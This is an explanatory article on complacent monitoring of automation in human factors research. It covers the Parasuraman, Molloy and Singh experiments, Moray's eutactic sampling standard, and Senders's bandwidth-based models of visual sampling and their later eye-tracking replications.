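# Optimal sampling rates as the test of complacent monitoring

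## What is complacent monitoring, and how has it been measured?

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, complacent monitoring means that a person responsible for watching an automated system checks it too little, usually because it has worked well so far. The standard examples, from aviation, are a pilot who stops cross-checking the autopilot and an air traffic controller who leaves it to the computer to spot aircraft on converging paths. Calling this "too little" checking implies that there is a right amount, and much of the dispute over the term concerns what that amount is and whether anyone can work it out.

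People who supervise automation usually have other work to do at the same time. A cook might leave a stew on a hob with a thermostat that should hold it at a simmer, and chop vegetables at the other end of the kitchen. The cook glances at the pot now and then. Researchers call this sampling, which means taking in the state of a process by separate looks instead of continuously. The sampling rate is the number of looks per unit of time, so a glance every ten minutes is a rate of six an hour. If the thermostat sticks and the stew boils hard, that is an automation failure, an occasion on which the automation does not do its job and a person would have to notice. If the thermostat sticks ten times in a year and the cook notices seven of those failures, the cook's detection rate is 70%.

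Suppose the stew burns five minutes after the thermostat sticks. Those five minutes are the response window, the time during which a person can still see the failure and correct it. A cook who looks every five minutes will catch every failure, but one who looks every ten minutes will catch about half, because a failure is equally likely to begin at any point between looks and only those that begin in the last five minutes are caught in time. If the looks are evenly spaced and the cook never overlooks a failure, the detection rate is the response window divided by the time between looks, up to a maximum of 100%. So a cook can miss half the failures without being absent-minded or trusting the thermostat too much, and we can't tell from the detection rate alone whether ten minutes is too long to leave the pot.

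### Early definitions

An early definition that researchers still quote comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA opened in April 1976 under an agreement with the US Federal Aviation Administration. Anyone in aviation could use it to report a hazard in confidence. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, most of them from pilots and other aircrew, and already listed automation among the problems they meant to study. In one case, the radar data processing at Miami's control centre failed for five minutes, along with the indicator for a frozen display, so the controllers saw an apparently normal picture and had no sign of the failure.

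The analysts who classified such reports used a coding manual that included complacency as a category. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the manual's definition, which is self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of ...". (Later papers tend to cite the 1976 quarterly report for this wording, but the word complacency does not occur there.) The definition suited analysts sorting accounts of past failures, because an analyst who reads that a crew missed a fault knows that the state of the system was not satisfactory. But the definition contains no test for whether the crew's assumption was *unjustified* before anyone knew of the fault, which is much harder to judge.

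In 1981 Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who worked on cockpit automation, gave a talk at an aviation safety seminar in Denver whose title asked whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. He described complacency as a psychological state marked by a "low index of suspicion", a phrase doctors use for how readily they consider a particular diagnosis. This defines complacency by a pilot's state of mind rather than behaviour, and the first doesn't always predict the second. A pilot who suspects nothing may still check every gauge on schedule out of habit, while a suspicious one may be too busy to look.

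SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, lists other definitions of complacency from the literature, including overconfidence, a mixture of confidence and contentment, and loss of situation awareness. It also cites critics who complain that the concept is so loose that an investigator can see complacency everywhere.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental work and identified three features that most definitions of complacency share. A person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard or optimal rate, and as a result performs observably worse, normally by missing a failure or noticing it very late.

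A missed failure is fairly easy to document, since an experimenter needs only a log of failures and responses. A shortfall in monitoring is harder to show, because it requires both a count of looks and an optimal rate to compare it with. The optimal rate, sometimes called the "normative rate", is the sampling rate that a stated model prescribes for a stated goal. The best-known experiment on complacency produced only the log of failures and responses.

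### The experiment of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh

An earlier experiment had tried to produce complacency in the laboratory, with little success. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen with sixteen aircraft for two hours. For half of the students, a computer aid flagged conflicts, meaning any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. The experimenters programmed the aid to miss two conflicts, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end, and expected students who had come to rely on it to miss them too. Students with the aid detected these conflicts 35 times out of 40, and students without it 36 times out of 40. The aided students took longer to detect the early conflict, averaging 28 seconds against 14, but the two groups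 hardly differed on the late one. However, each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, and the students had no other task to distract them.

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America added competing tasks and cut the response window to ten seconds. Their 1992 report described the main experiment. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) then reported it together with a second experiment, with 40 participants across the two.

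In the main experiment, 24 adults ran a flight simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window. They also switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two main tanks at a set level, while flow rates varied and a pump occasionally dropped out. The third task, monitoring four engine gauges for temperature and pressure, was automated. The pointers on the gauges normally fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments, one pointer began to fluctuate around a point away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction. When the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, so participants could detect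 the malfunction only by watching the pointer. They had ten seconds to press the key for that gauge before the malfunction cleared by itself.

During training, participants did all three tasks by hand, and the experimenters asked them to give each task equal attention. For the experiment itself, the experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. They also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. The instructions, as given in the 1992 report, did not specify how much a missed malfunction mattered relative to a drifting target or a low tank.

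The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant for some participants, at a high level for half of them and a low level for the other half. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. The prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed attitude that a person forms on first meeting a device and that every similar encounter reinforces. Such an attitude should form when reliability stays constant but not when it keeps changing.

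Accounts of the experiment disagree about the two levels of automation reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives 88% and 52%, while the 1992 report gives 87.5% and 56.25%. The counts support the 1992 figures, since the automation caught 14 of 16 malfunctions in a high-reliability block and 9 of 16 in a low-reliability one. A rate of 52% is impossible with 16 malfunctions, because catching eight gives 50% and catching nine gives 56.25%. A participant therefore had two automation failures to catch in ten minutes at the high level and seven at the low level, or 12 and 42 an hour. Even the high level was poor compared with the systems Parasuraman and colleagues had in mind when they considered what the result might mean in practice, which had a reliability of 99% or more.

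Participants whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for those whose automation had constant reliability. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the eleven later blocks. For the last twenty minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to handle all sixteen malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

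In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly every malfunction, whether reliability was constant or variable, so the malfunctions were evidently visible and ten seconds was long enough to respond. People missed failures when they had to divide their attention, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

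Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance, and they tried to rule out other explanations. The two groups had been equally good at monitoring the gauges under manual control. Their reaction times did not differ, so neither group was trading accuracy for speed. More frequent failures could not explain the variable group's advantage either, because within the constant group, people with seven failures per block did no better than people with two, which somewhat surprised the experimenters. The groups also did equally well at tracking and fuel management.

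That last finding is the experiment's best evidence for a real lapse. If the constant-reliability group had neglected the gauges to do the manual tasks better, we would expect some improvement in those tasks, but there was no sign of any. They appear to have missed two failures in three without gaining anything. Still, with 24 people, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that there was none. In a companion experiment in the same 1992 report, with the same tasks, fuel scores varied so much from person to person that an apparent benefit of automation was not significant. A modest gain from ignoring the gauges could have gone undetected for the same reason.

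### Detection is not looking

The experimenters did not record where participants looked. They measured detection, reaction time and error on the manual tasks, and inferred complacency from the missed failures. Participants could have missed failures because they checked the gauges infrequently or because they looked and didn't notice. With a response window of ten seconds, a participant who checked every 30 seconds and never overlooked anything would catch 33% of failures, and one who checked every 12 seconds would catch about 83%. The result could therefore reflect a difference in sampling rate. But a participant who checked every ten seconds and recognised a shifted pointer only one time in three would also catch 33%, with three times as many looks. The pointers were always moving, so a quick glance while thinking about the fuel tanks might not be enough to notice a shift. Later experiments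 built around a single failure examined whether participants looked without noticing.

The response window matters just as much. Conflicts stayed visible for 90 seconds on Thackray and Touchstone's radar screen, so someone who looked every 30 seconds would have caught them all, ignoring the fact that a conflict took longer to make out than a shifted pointer. Looking that often would have seemed vigilant in their laboratory but complacent in Parasuraman's.

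Researchers also had rougher ways to estimate how actively people were looking. Thackray and Touchstone added a second, obvious kind of event, three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude, and used the time people took to notice it as an estimate of how actively they were scanning. That time did not increase over the two hours, and it was not longer with the computer aid than without it. In the companion experiment of 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants afterwards which small deviations in the automation they had noticed. Participants reported noticing 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. The researchers called this supervision "adequate" for tracking and monitoring and less so for fuel management, but they did not specify a standard of adequacy.

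An eye tracker would not have supplied that standard. Suppose it had shown that the constant-reliability group looked at the gauges every 30 seconds and the variable-reliability group every 12. Both groups had the same tasks and, on average, the same number of failures to catch, so if one sampling rate was optimal for everybody, at least one group was not sampling at that rate. The eye-tracking data would not show which. The people who caught 33% of the failures may have looked too little, or the people who caught 82%, unsettled by the automation's changing reliability, may have looked more than they needed to. Deciding between these explanations requires a model of the optimal rate for this particular set of tasks. The experimenters did not have one, and Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built it only later, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*.

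Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the whole line of research because a missed failure does not by itself prove that anyone looked too rarely. The participants who missed two failures in three may have looked too rarely, or they may have missed failures that a sensible monitor with two other tasks would also have missed.

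## Why compare a monitor's looking with an optimal rate?

Moray, a psychologist who studied attention, and Inagaki, an engineer who works on human-machine systems, set out their objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Moray returned to it in 2003 in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's attention is limited, so time spent looking at one display is time taken from something else.
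2. Automation that rarely fails deserves few looks, because almost every look will find nothing wrong.
3. Anyone who looks only now and then will miss some failures, because some will begin and end between looks.
4. So even a person who looks exactly as often as they should will miss some failures.
5. A missed failure therefore does not show that the person was complacent. Only sampling below the optimal rate shows that.

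In Vincenzi's conference volume *HPSAA II* (2004), Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson concluded from this argument that, because complacency concerns attention, experimenters should measure both attention and psychological factors, such as trust, that may influence it.

The optimal rate depends on how much harm a missed failure would do as well as on how likely a failure is, so even very reliable automation may deserve frequent looks if a failure would be catastrophic. The rate may also depend on how fast the displayed information can change.

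### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical monitors

Moray named the three possible results of the comparison. A complacent monitor samples below the optimal rate, a eutactic monitor samples at it, and a sceptical monitor samples above it. ("Eutactic" comes from the Greek for "well ordered". Some reference lists misprint it as "eutectic", a term for alloys.) The labels describe how often people look, not how they feel. A contented pilot who trusts the autopilot completely but checks it at the optimal rate is eutactic, while an anxious pilot who is too busy to check it often enough is complacent. Judged by Wiener's "low index of suspicion", the contented pilot would be complacent and the anxious one would not.

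A eutactic monitor can miss most failures. Suppose the monitor looks every *T* seconds and a failure stays visible for *d* seconds, with *d* less than *T*. As with the cook's stew, the chance of catching the failure is *d*/*T*. If the optimal interval for a display is 30 seconds and its failures last ten seconds, a monitor who looks exactly that often misses two thirds of them without being complacent. These numbers are illustrative.

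| Time between looks | Looks per hour | Ten-second failures caught | Label if 30 seconds is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 | 17% | Complacent |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 33% | Eutactic |
| 15 seconds | 240 | 67% | Sceptical |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 100% | Sceptical |
| 5 seconds | 720 | 100% | Sceptical |

These figures assume that looks are evenly spaced, which is the best case for a given number of looks. If looks come at random moments, averaging one every *T* seconds, the chance of catching a failure is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). With *T* still 30 seconds and *d* still ten, the chance is about 28% instead of 33%, because some of the gaps are much longer than 30 seconds.

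A single missed failure is only weak evidence of how often a monitor was looking. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the monitor was looking every 30 seconds or every 60. A monitor who looks every 30 seconds misses a given failure 67% of the time, compared with 83% for one who looks every 60 seconds. One miss should therefore raise the investigator's probability for the 60-second interval from 50% to about 56%.

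A long record is more informative. In the 1993 experiment, a participant whose automation stayed at the high reliability level faced 24 failures over two hours. A monitor looking every 30 seconds would catch eight on average, and one looking every 60 seconds would catch four. Even so, some of the misses may be failures that the monitor looked at but did not notice.

The argument is much weaker when failures last a long time, as the 90-second conflicts did on Thackray and Touchstone's radar screen. If the optimal interval for that screen was 30 seconds, optimal sampling could not explain a miss. Either the monitor went more than 90 seconds without looking, and so sampled much less often than optimal, or the monitor looked and didn't notice the conflict.

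### What the argument changes

If a eutactic monitor can miss most failures, the system's designer may be at fault. Moray and Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes this passage in *Complacency*, its discussion of how accident investigators use the word.

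Under the formula *d*/*T*, the operator in the example would have to look every ten seconds to catch every failure, or 360 times an hour instead of 120, which would leave much less time for other work. A designer could get the same result by keeping each failure visible for 30 seconds, for instance with a warning light that stays on until someone presses a button. This helps only if the fault can still be corrected after 30 seconds. If an engine will seize after ten, the operator needs an alarm loud enough to interrupt other work.

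Comparing a monitor's looking with an optimal rate also shows when someone looks too much. An experimenter who scores people only by the failures they catch will rate a monitor who looks every 15 seconds above one who looks every 30, and will see no difference between looking every ten seconds and every five. But the extra looks take time from other tasks, so a pilot may let a tank run low or miss an aircraft outside the window. An airline that responds to a missed failure by telling every crew to monitor more closely may be giving bad advice to crews who were already sceptical.

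If the argument is right, researchers also have to measure looking separately from detection. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh only watched participants informally on video and saw no systematic difference in how the groups scanned the screen. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with 24 new participants, six in each reliability condition, and recorded their gaze 30 times a second. They kept the original tasks, malfunctions and response window.

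Participants whose automation stayed at high reliability detected the fewest failures. They also went the longest between looks at the gauges, so they probably missed some failures because they looked less often. Participants whose automation stayed at low reliability did about as well as those whose automation varied, whereas their counterparts in the 1993 study had done as badly as the high-reliability group. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that a difference in procedure explained the discrepancy, since they could not find every detail of the original procedure.

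The eye-tracking data also showed a change that the detection scores did not. In the high-reliability condition, the time between looks grew over the first three ten-minute blocks and then shrank towards that of the other participants. Bagheri and Jamieson counted this against complacency because complacency should set in after long exposure to reliable automation. But this doesn't follow on Moray's definition, by which a person who starts well below the optimal rate and gradually approaches it is complacent until they reach it.

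Across the whole experiment, longer gaps between looks went with lower detection rates. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in the gap accounted for about a third of the variation in detection. That is a substantial link, but luck could also have affected detection, as could failures that people looked at without recognising. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that more general conclusions would require an optimal rate to compare the results with, and *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* was their attempt to provide one.

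### Optimal given what information?

An optimal rate depends on how often the automation fails, which the operator may not know. Suppose a cook's thermostat has worked perfectly for five years, but it belongs to a faulty batch that has now begun to stick once a day. The true failure rate means the cook should look at the stew far more often than usual, but the usual glance is enough given what the cook could know before the manufacturer announces a recall. The manufacturer would benefit from learning that its customers now look too rarely, but calling them complacent would be odd.

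The most defensible standard is probably the sampling rate that would be optimal given the evidence that the operator had or could easily have obtained. An operator can fall short of it by misjudging how reliable the automation is, or by judging this correctly and still looking too rarely. If we judged people by what they believed instead, someone who had decided for no good reason that a machine could never fail would count as eutactic while ignoring it completely. The phrase "unjustified assumption" in the Aviation Safety Reporting System's coding manual seems to refer to this sort of person.

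This standard is awkward to apply because how much evidence operators have depends partly on how often they look. At the high level of reliability in these experiments, the automation corrected 84 malfunctions an hour and missed 12. A participant who noticed every correction but only a third of the failures would see 84 successes and four failures, and might conclude that the automation was 95% reliable when it was actually 87.5% reliable. That would seem to justify looking even less, and the participant would then miss more of the failures. A careful participant could allow for failures that came and went between looks, but would need to know roughly how long a failure lasted. Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that the automation would sometimes fail, but did not tell them when they had missed a failure.

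They also asked participants after each session to rate their trust in the automation on a ten-point scale. The ratings did not differ significantly between conditions, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the poor detection might not reflect excessive trust. But by their own calculation the test had a statistical power of only 0.3, so it would probably have missed a real difference. Participants who trusted the automation more tended to wait longer between looks, with a correlation of 0.34. Trust ratings can't show whether the trust was excessive, because a high rating may be justified if the machine is very reliable.

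### Optimal for whom?

A sampling rate can also be optimal for an employer but too low for the public. Suppose a night worker at a chemical plant does paperwork and occasionally checks the level of a storage tank. If the tank overflows, the plant loses some of its product and the rest runs into a river that supplies a village. The employer cares about the paperwork and the lost product, and by that measure a look every half hour might be optimal, which would make the worker eutactic. The villagers don't benefit from the paperwork, so they would prefer a look every five minutes, and by their measure the same worker is complacent.

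An optimal rate is always optimal for a stated goal, so there is no contradiction here. But we can't fully understand "complacent" until we know whose goal the speaker has in mind. If an accident inquiry uses the village's goal, it should probably criticize the employer who set the worker's priorities.

Laboratory tasks have a milder version of the same problem. Bagheri and Jamieson described the three tasks in their simulation as equally important, but a participant can't work out from that how many missed malfunctions are as bad as one empty fuel tank. Without knowing this, two sensible people could choose quite different sampling rates.

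### Is "complacency" only a folk label?

Some critics doubt that the term "complacency" is worth refining. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that a science has borrowed without making it precise enough to test. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, that they can't be falsified, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

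The complaint that complacency can't be falsified is fair when applied to the way people often use the word. If they judge whether a pilot was complacent only by whether he missed a warning, no observation could count against complacency as the explanation for a miss.

The term "complacency" may be overextended in railway safety. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch studied accidents and near misses among track workers going back to 2005, and Aerossurance reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, in 75% of cases. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from a work site while trains were still running. They had done the same earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be safe again after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor. But they were not supervising automation, and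 calling them complacent doesn't establish how likely a train was during the walk or how hard it would have been to have the line closed. We would need to know both to judge their decision. One safe walk is also poor evidence of safety, because even if one walk in a hundred ended in a near miss, 99 teams in a hundred would come back thinking the walk was safe.

Moray's definition avoids most of these complaints. It replaces a state of mind with a count of looks and a calculated rate, much as Dekker and Hollnagel recommended when they urged researchers to study the characteristics of performance instead of uncertain mental states. They also wanted a model to determine what researchers measure, and a model of optimal sampling requires a failure rate, a response window and a record of looks. The claim that someone is complacent can then turn out to be false, but only if researchers choose the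 model before they see the data. Someone who looks every 30 seconds is eutactic if the optimal interval is 30 seconds and complacent if it is 20, so a researcher who picks the interval afterwards can reach either verdict.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They argued that researchers could measure such constructs, and in many experiments already had, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, with support from computational models. They also rejected the charge that the constructs could not be falsified. However, they were defending situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust in automation, not complacency. A successful defence of trust doesn't extend to complacency, because an experimenter can measure trust with a rating scale, but to measure complacency in Moray's sense, they also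 need to know how much looking would have been enough.

The critics also worried about how such words are used outside the laboratory. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, called it "an ethical cop-out" to defend a construct as only a convenient summary of certain measurements that doesn't claim to describe anything real in a person's head. Researchers and lay people treat complacency and situation awareness as real things, and in investigations, court cases and inquests, practitioners are now accused of having lost situation awareness. The same objection applies to Moray's definition, however precise it is. A worker can be complacent in Moray's sense because an employer exaggerated a machine's reliability, but a coroner who hears the word will probably take it as a criticism of the worker.

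For this reason Innes-Jones, in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, would drop the word "complacency". She argued that a negative term may predispose investigators to blame an individual, and proposed that they ask instead how the person perceived the risk and how much risk they were willing to tolerate. These questions correspond quite closely to the inputs to an optimal rate. A monitor who looks too rarely may have underestimated how often the automation fails, in which case better information should help. Or the monitor may have known the failure rate but cared less about a miss than other people would, and then better information about the machine would not make them look more often.

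## How often does a changing signal need to be looked at?

A gauge that changes quickly needs more looks than one that changes slowly, because each reading goes out of date sooner. In the 1950s, the human-factors researcher John Senders used a theorem from communications engineering to derive a formula for the optimal rate of looking. To apply it, we only need to know how fast the signal can change, not how often the automation fails or how serious a missed failure would be.

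### Bandwidth and the sampling theorem

Suppose the pointer on a gauge swings from left to right and back once every ten seconds, a frequency of 0.1 hertz (cycles per second). Someone who looks exactly every ten seconds will find the pointer in the same place each time and may conclude that it is stuck, but someone who looks every four seconds will find it in different places and can work out how it is swinging.

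Most pointers move less regularly, but engineers can describe an irregular movement as the sum of many regular swings, some slow and some fast. The bandwidth, *W*, is the frequency of the fastest swing. A room thermometer has a very low bandwidth, while the speedometer of a car in city traffic has a higher one.

The sampling theorem, which engineers usually credit to Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, states that 2*W* evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct a signal with no frequency above *W* hertz. For a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz, that means one look every five seconds. (If the pointer swings regularly at exactly 0.1 hertz, looks five seconds apart could catch it in the middle of its swing every time. Looking slightly more often solves this.) Below 2*W* samples a second, two different movements can produce identical readings, so an observer couldn't tell from the readings which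 had occurred.

A person who can also see the pointer's speed and direction learns more from each look. An extension of the theorem shows that *W* looks a second are then enough, half as many as before.

### Senders's formulas

Senders imagined an ideal observer who wants to reconstruct the movement of every pointer on a panel to a stated accuracy. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, gave three formulas for each instrument:

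- Looks per second: *F* = 2*W*
- Information per look, in bits: *H* = log₂(*A*/*E*)
- Duration of a look, in seconds: *D* = *KH* + *C*

*A* is the typical distance of the pointer from its average position, and *E* is the typical error the observer can tolerate in reading it. Both are root-mean-square values, which give extra weight to large values. *K* is the time a person needs to take in one bit, the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. *C* is a fixed time that covers moving the eyes and the shortest possible look.

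If a pointer typically strays 20 units from its average and the observer can tolerate an error of 10, *A*/*E* is 2 and each look supplies one bit. If the observer can tolerate an error of only 5, each look must supply two bits. Senders and colleagues thought 0.2 seconds per bit was a reasonable value for *K*. With a *C* of 0.1 seconds, the one-bit look would take 0.3 seconds and the two-bit look 0.5. In this model, an observer who needs more accuracy has to look for longer each time, but not more often.

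Multiplying *F* by *D* gives the share of the observer's time that an instrument takes up. If the shares for a whole panel add up to more than 100%, nobody can keep up with the panel. Senders wanted designers to do this calculation before adding another instrument.

His first experiment used four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 hertz. We can assume that each look lasts 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes between instruments. Senders and colleagues took this average from earlier studies of people reading instruments.

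| Bandwidth | Looks per second | Time between looks | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 Hz | 0.16 | 6.3 seconds | 6.4% |
| 0.16 Hz | 0.32 | 3.1 seconds | 12.8% |
| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 1.6 seconds | 25.6% |
| 0.64 Hz | 1.28 | 0.8 seconds | 51.2% |
| All four | 2.40 | | 96% |

The four dials therefore take up almost all of the observer's time. A fifth dial with a bandwidth of only 0.1 hertz would raise the total to 2.6 looks a second, which would take 104% of the time. Any observer would then have to sample at least one dial at a rate below 2*W*. It would be a mistake to call them complacent, because the designer gave them too much to look at.

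### Three models of when to look

The formulas give an average number of looks but not when each look should happen. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) distinguishes three models in Senders's work.

In the periodic model, the observer looks at each dial every 1/(2*W*) seconds, regardless of what the pointer was doing at the last look. This is simple with one dial, but with several, two looks will sometimes be due at the same moment and the observer will have to delay one of them.

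In the random constrained model, the observer chooses the next dial at random, with a probability equal to the dial's bandwidth divided by the panel's total bandwidth, so faster dials are chosen more often. For the four dials in the table, the probabilities are about 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%. The model also predicts how often the eyes move between any two dials. Moves between the two fastest dials, in either direction, should account for about 28% of all pairs of successive looks (2 × 0.27 × 0.53).

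In this model, a look at the fastest dial has a 53% chance of being followed by another look at the same dial. The eyes don't move between the two looks, so a camera records them as one long look. If *P* is the probability of choosing a dial, the recorded rate is 2*W*(1 − *P*). For the fastest dial, the camera should record about 0.6 looks a second instead of 1.28. If researchers compare the recorded rate directly with 2*W*, an observer who follows the model exactly will therefore seem to look too rarely.

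In the conditional model, the time of the next look depends on what the last one showed. The closer the pointer was to a danger mark, the sooner the observer should look again. Senders and colleagues published several versions. In the simplest, the observer looks again when the probability that the pointer is past the mark reaches a small, tolerated level.

To calculate it, suppose the pointer's average position is zero, its standard deviation is *σ*, and an observer last saw it at *Y*. The best forecast of its position *τ* seconds later is *ρY*, where *ρ* is the correlation between readings *τ* seconds apart. As *τ* increases, the correlation falls from 1 towards 0, so the forecast moves from *Y* towards the average, and the uncertainty around it, *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²), grows from zero towards *σ*.

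Suppose the danger mark is two standard deviations above the average, the observer tolerates a 1% chance that the pointer is past it, and the correlation falls exponentially, reaching 37% after ten seconds. These assumptions give the following waiting times.

| Last reading | Time until the next look |
|---|---|
| At the average | 6.7 seconds |
| Halfway to the mark | 1.3 seconds |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.3 seconds |
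| At the mark | None |

The signal's general character is the same in every row, but the appropriate wait before the next look varies from nearly seven seconds to zero. A researcher who judged the observer by an average rate of looking could not tell whether the looks came at the right times.

### What Senders found

In the four-dial experiment, five students watched the panel for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a switch whenever a pointer passed a set limit. A film camera recorded where they looked. Their rate of looking rose almost linearly with bandwidth (correlation 0.98). The slope was 2.44, whereas the theorem predicts 2, so they looked somewhat more often than they needed to.

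The result suggested a new interpretation of an older study. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during instrument landings and used the number of looks at each instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked at some instruments more often because their pointers moved faster. Nobody could check this because Fitts's group had not recorded the instrument readings.

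A second set of experiments, which Senders and colleagues ran for NASA, was less tidy. Five high-school students watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz. These also add up to 1.2 hertz, so the students should again have been almost fully occupied. The experimenters filmed them after ten hours of practice. A missing signal and a faulty camera spoiled two recordings of the basic experiment, which left three students. The table shows their average rates, corrected for repeated looks at the same dial.

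| Bandwidth | 2*W*, looks per second | Students' looks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 Hz | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The students looked at the slowest dial about every 4.5 seconds, although the theorem required a look only every 17 seconds. They looked at the fastest dial less often than the theorem required. If we treated 2*W* as the optimal rate and applied Moray's labels literally, the students would be sceptical about four dials and complacent about two. The slope was 1.34, well below the 2.4 of the earlier experiment.

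Senders and colleagues offered several explanations. People may forget a reading during a long gap and so need extra looks at a slow dial. The fast signals may have been slightly weaker than the slow ones. Movement is easier to see on a fast dial, and an observer who can see it needs fewer looks. The signals were also sums of sine waves, which made the pointers' movement rather predictable. When the experimenters replaced these signals with filtered random noise, the students complained that the task had become much harder. Their sampling rates came closer to 2*W*, although they still looked too often at the slow dials. The share of time they spent looking away from the panel fell from about 5% to 0.5%. Senders and colleagues analysed only two students in this condition.

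In another experiment, two of the six pointers moved largely together, with a correlation of 0.9. Reading one pointer then gave most of the information about the other, so an ideal observer could have spent much less time on the pair. The students spent only about 7% less time on it than the experimenters would have expected for unrelated pointers, and only one of the five noticed the connection. Many cockpit instruments are linked in this way. For example, an aircraft that dives usually gains speed as it loses height. Adding up the bandwidths of linked instruments as if they were independent overstates how much the pilot needs to look at them.

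The most interesting result for the study of complacency came from a student whose fastest dial did not move at all during her recording. Other students looked at that dial about 30 times a minute when it was working. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and nine in the third. She looked once in each of the eighth and ninth minutes, and not at all in the tenth. She spent the time she saved looking at the other five dials.

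She behaved sensibly by the standard of bandwidth, because a pointer that never moves has a bandwidth of zero and needs no looks. But if the signal had come back in the eleventh minute, she would probably have missed the first few times the pointer passed its limit, and an observer who saw only those misses might well have called her complacent.

### The Delft replications

Senders could not compare where his students looked at each moment with where the pointers were, so he couldn't find out whether they looked conditionally. In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the six-dial experiment at Delft University of Technology with an eye tracker that recorded gaze 2,000 times a second. Their 86 participants watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with the original bandwidths, and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line.

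The average results were close to Senders's, even though the participants had practised for only 20 seconds with a single dial. The slope of glances against bandwidth was between 0.61 and 0.68, depending on how many videos the participants had already seen. Senders reported a slope of 0.61 for his combined six-dial experiments in his 1983 thesis.

Eisma and colleagues compared these slopes with the theoretical 2, which makes the discrepancy look much larger than it is. Neither their figure nor the 0.61 includes repeated looks at the same dial. Without those looks, even people who followed the random constrained model perfectly would have shown a slope of only about 1.2 for these six dials. The participants still spread their looks more evenly than the model prescribes.

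The new recordings also showed that the participants looked at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They were also more likely to look when the pointer was moving fast, whether towards the line or away from it. When pointers were moving at high speeds, participants were about as likely to look at the slow dials as the fast ones. The slope also depended on the layout of the panel. It was 1.00 with the two fastest dials in the middle column, but fell to around 0.4 in some layouts with fast dials at the corners.

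If people learn a pointer's speed only by looking at it, it is unclear how the speed could make them look. Bakay (2022) pointed out in *Effect of gaze-contingent windows on visual sampling* that Senders's models left out peripheral vision. Senders had spaced the dials to stop people from reading them out of the corner of the eye. But in an earlier study, he and two colleagues had found that people could distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart almost perfectly on a dial 40 degrees away from where they were looking.

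Bakay tested the idea with 33 students for a master's thesis, and Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) published the results in *Expectancy or Salience?*. Each student watched seven one-minute videos twice, once with the whole screen visible and once with the screen blank except inside a circle that followed their gaze and was slightly larger than a single dial.

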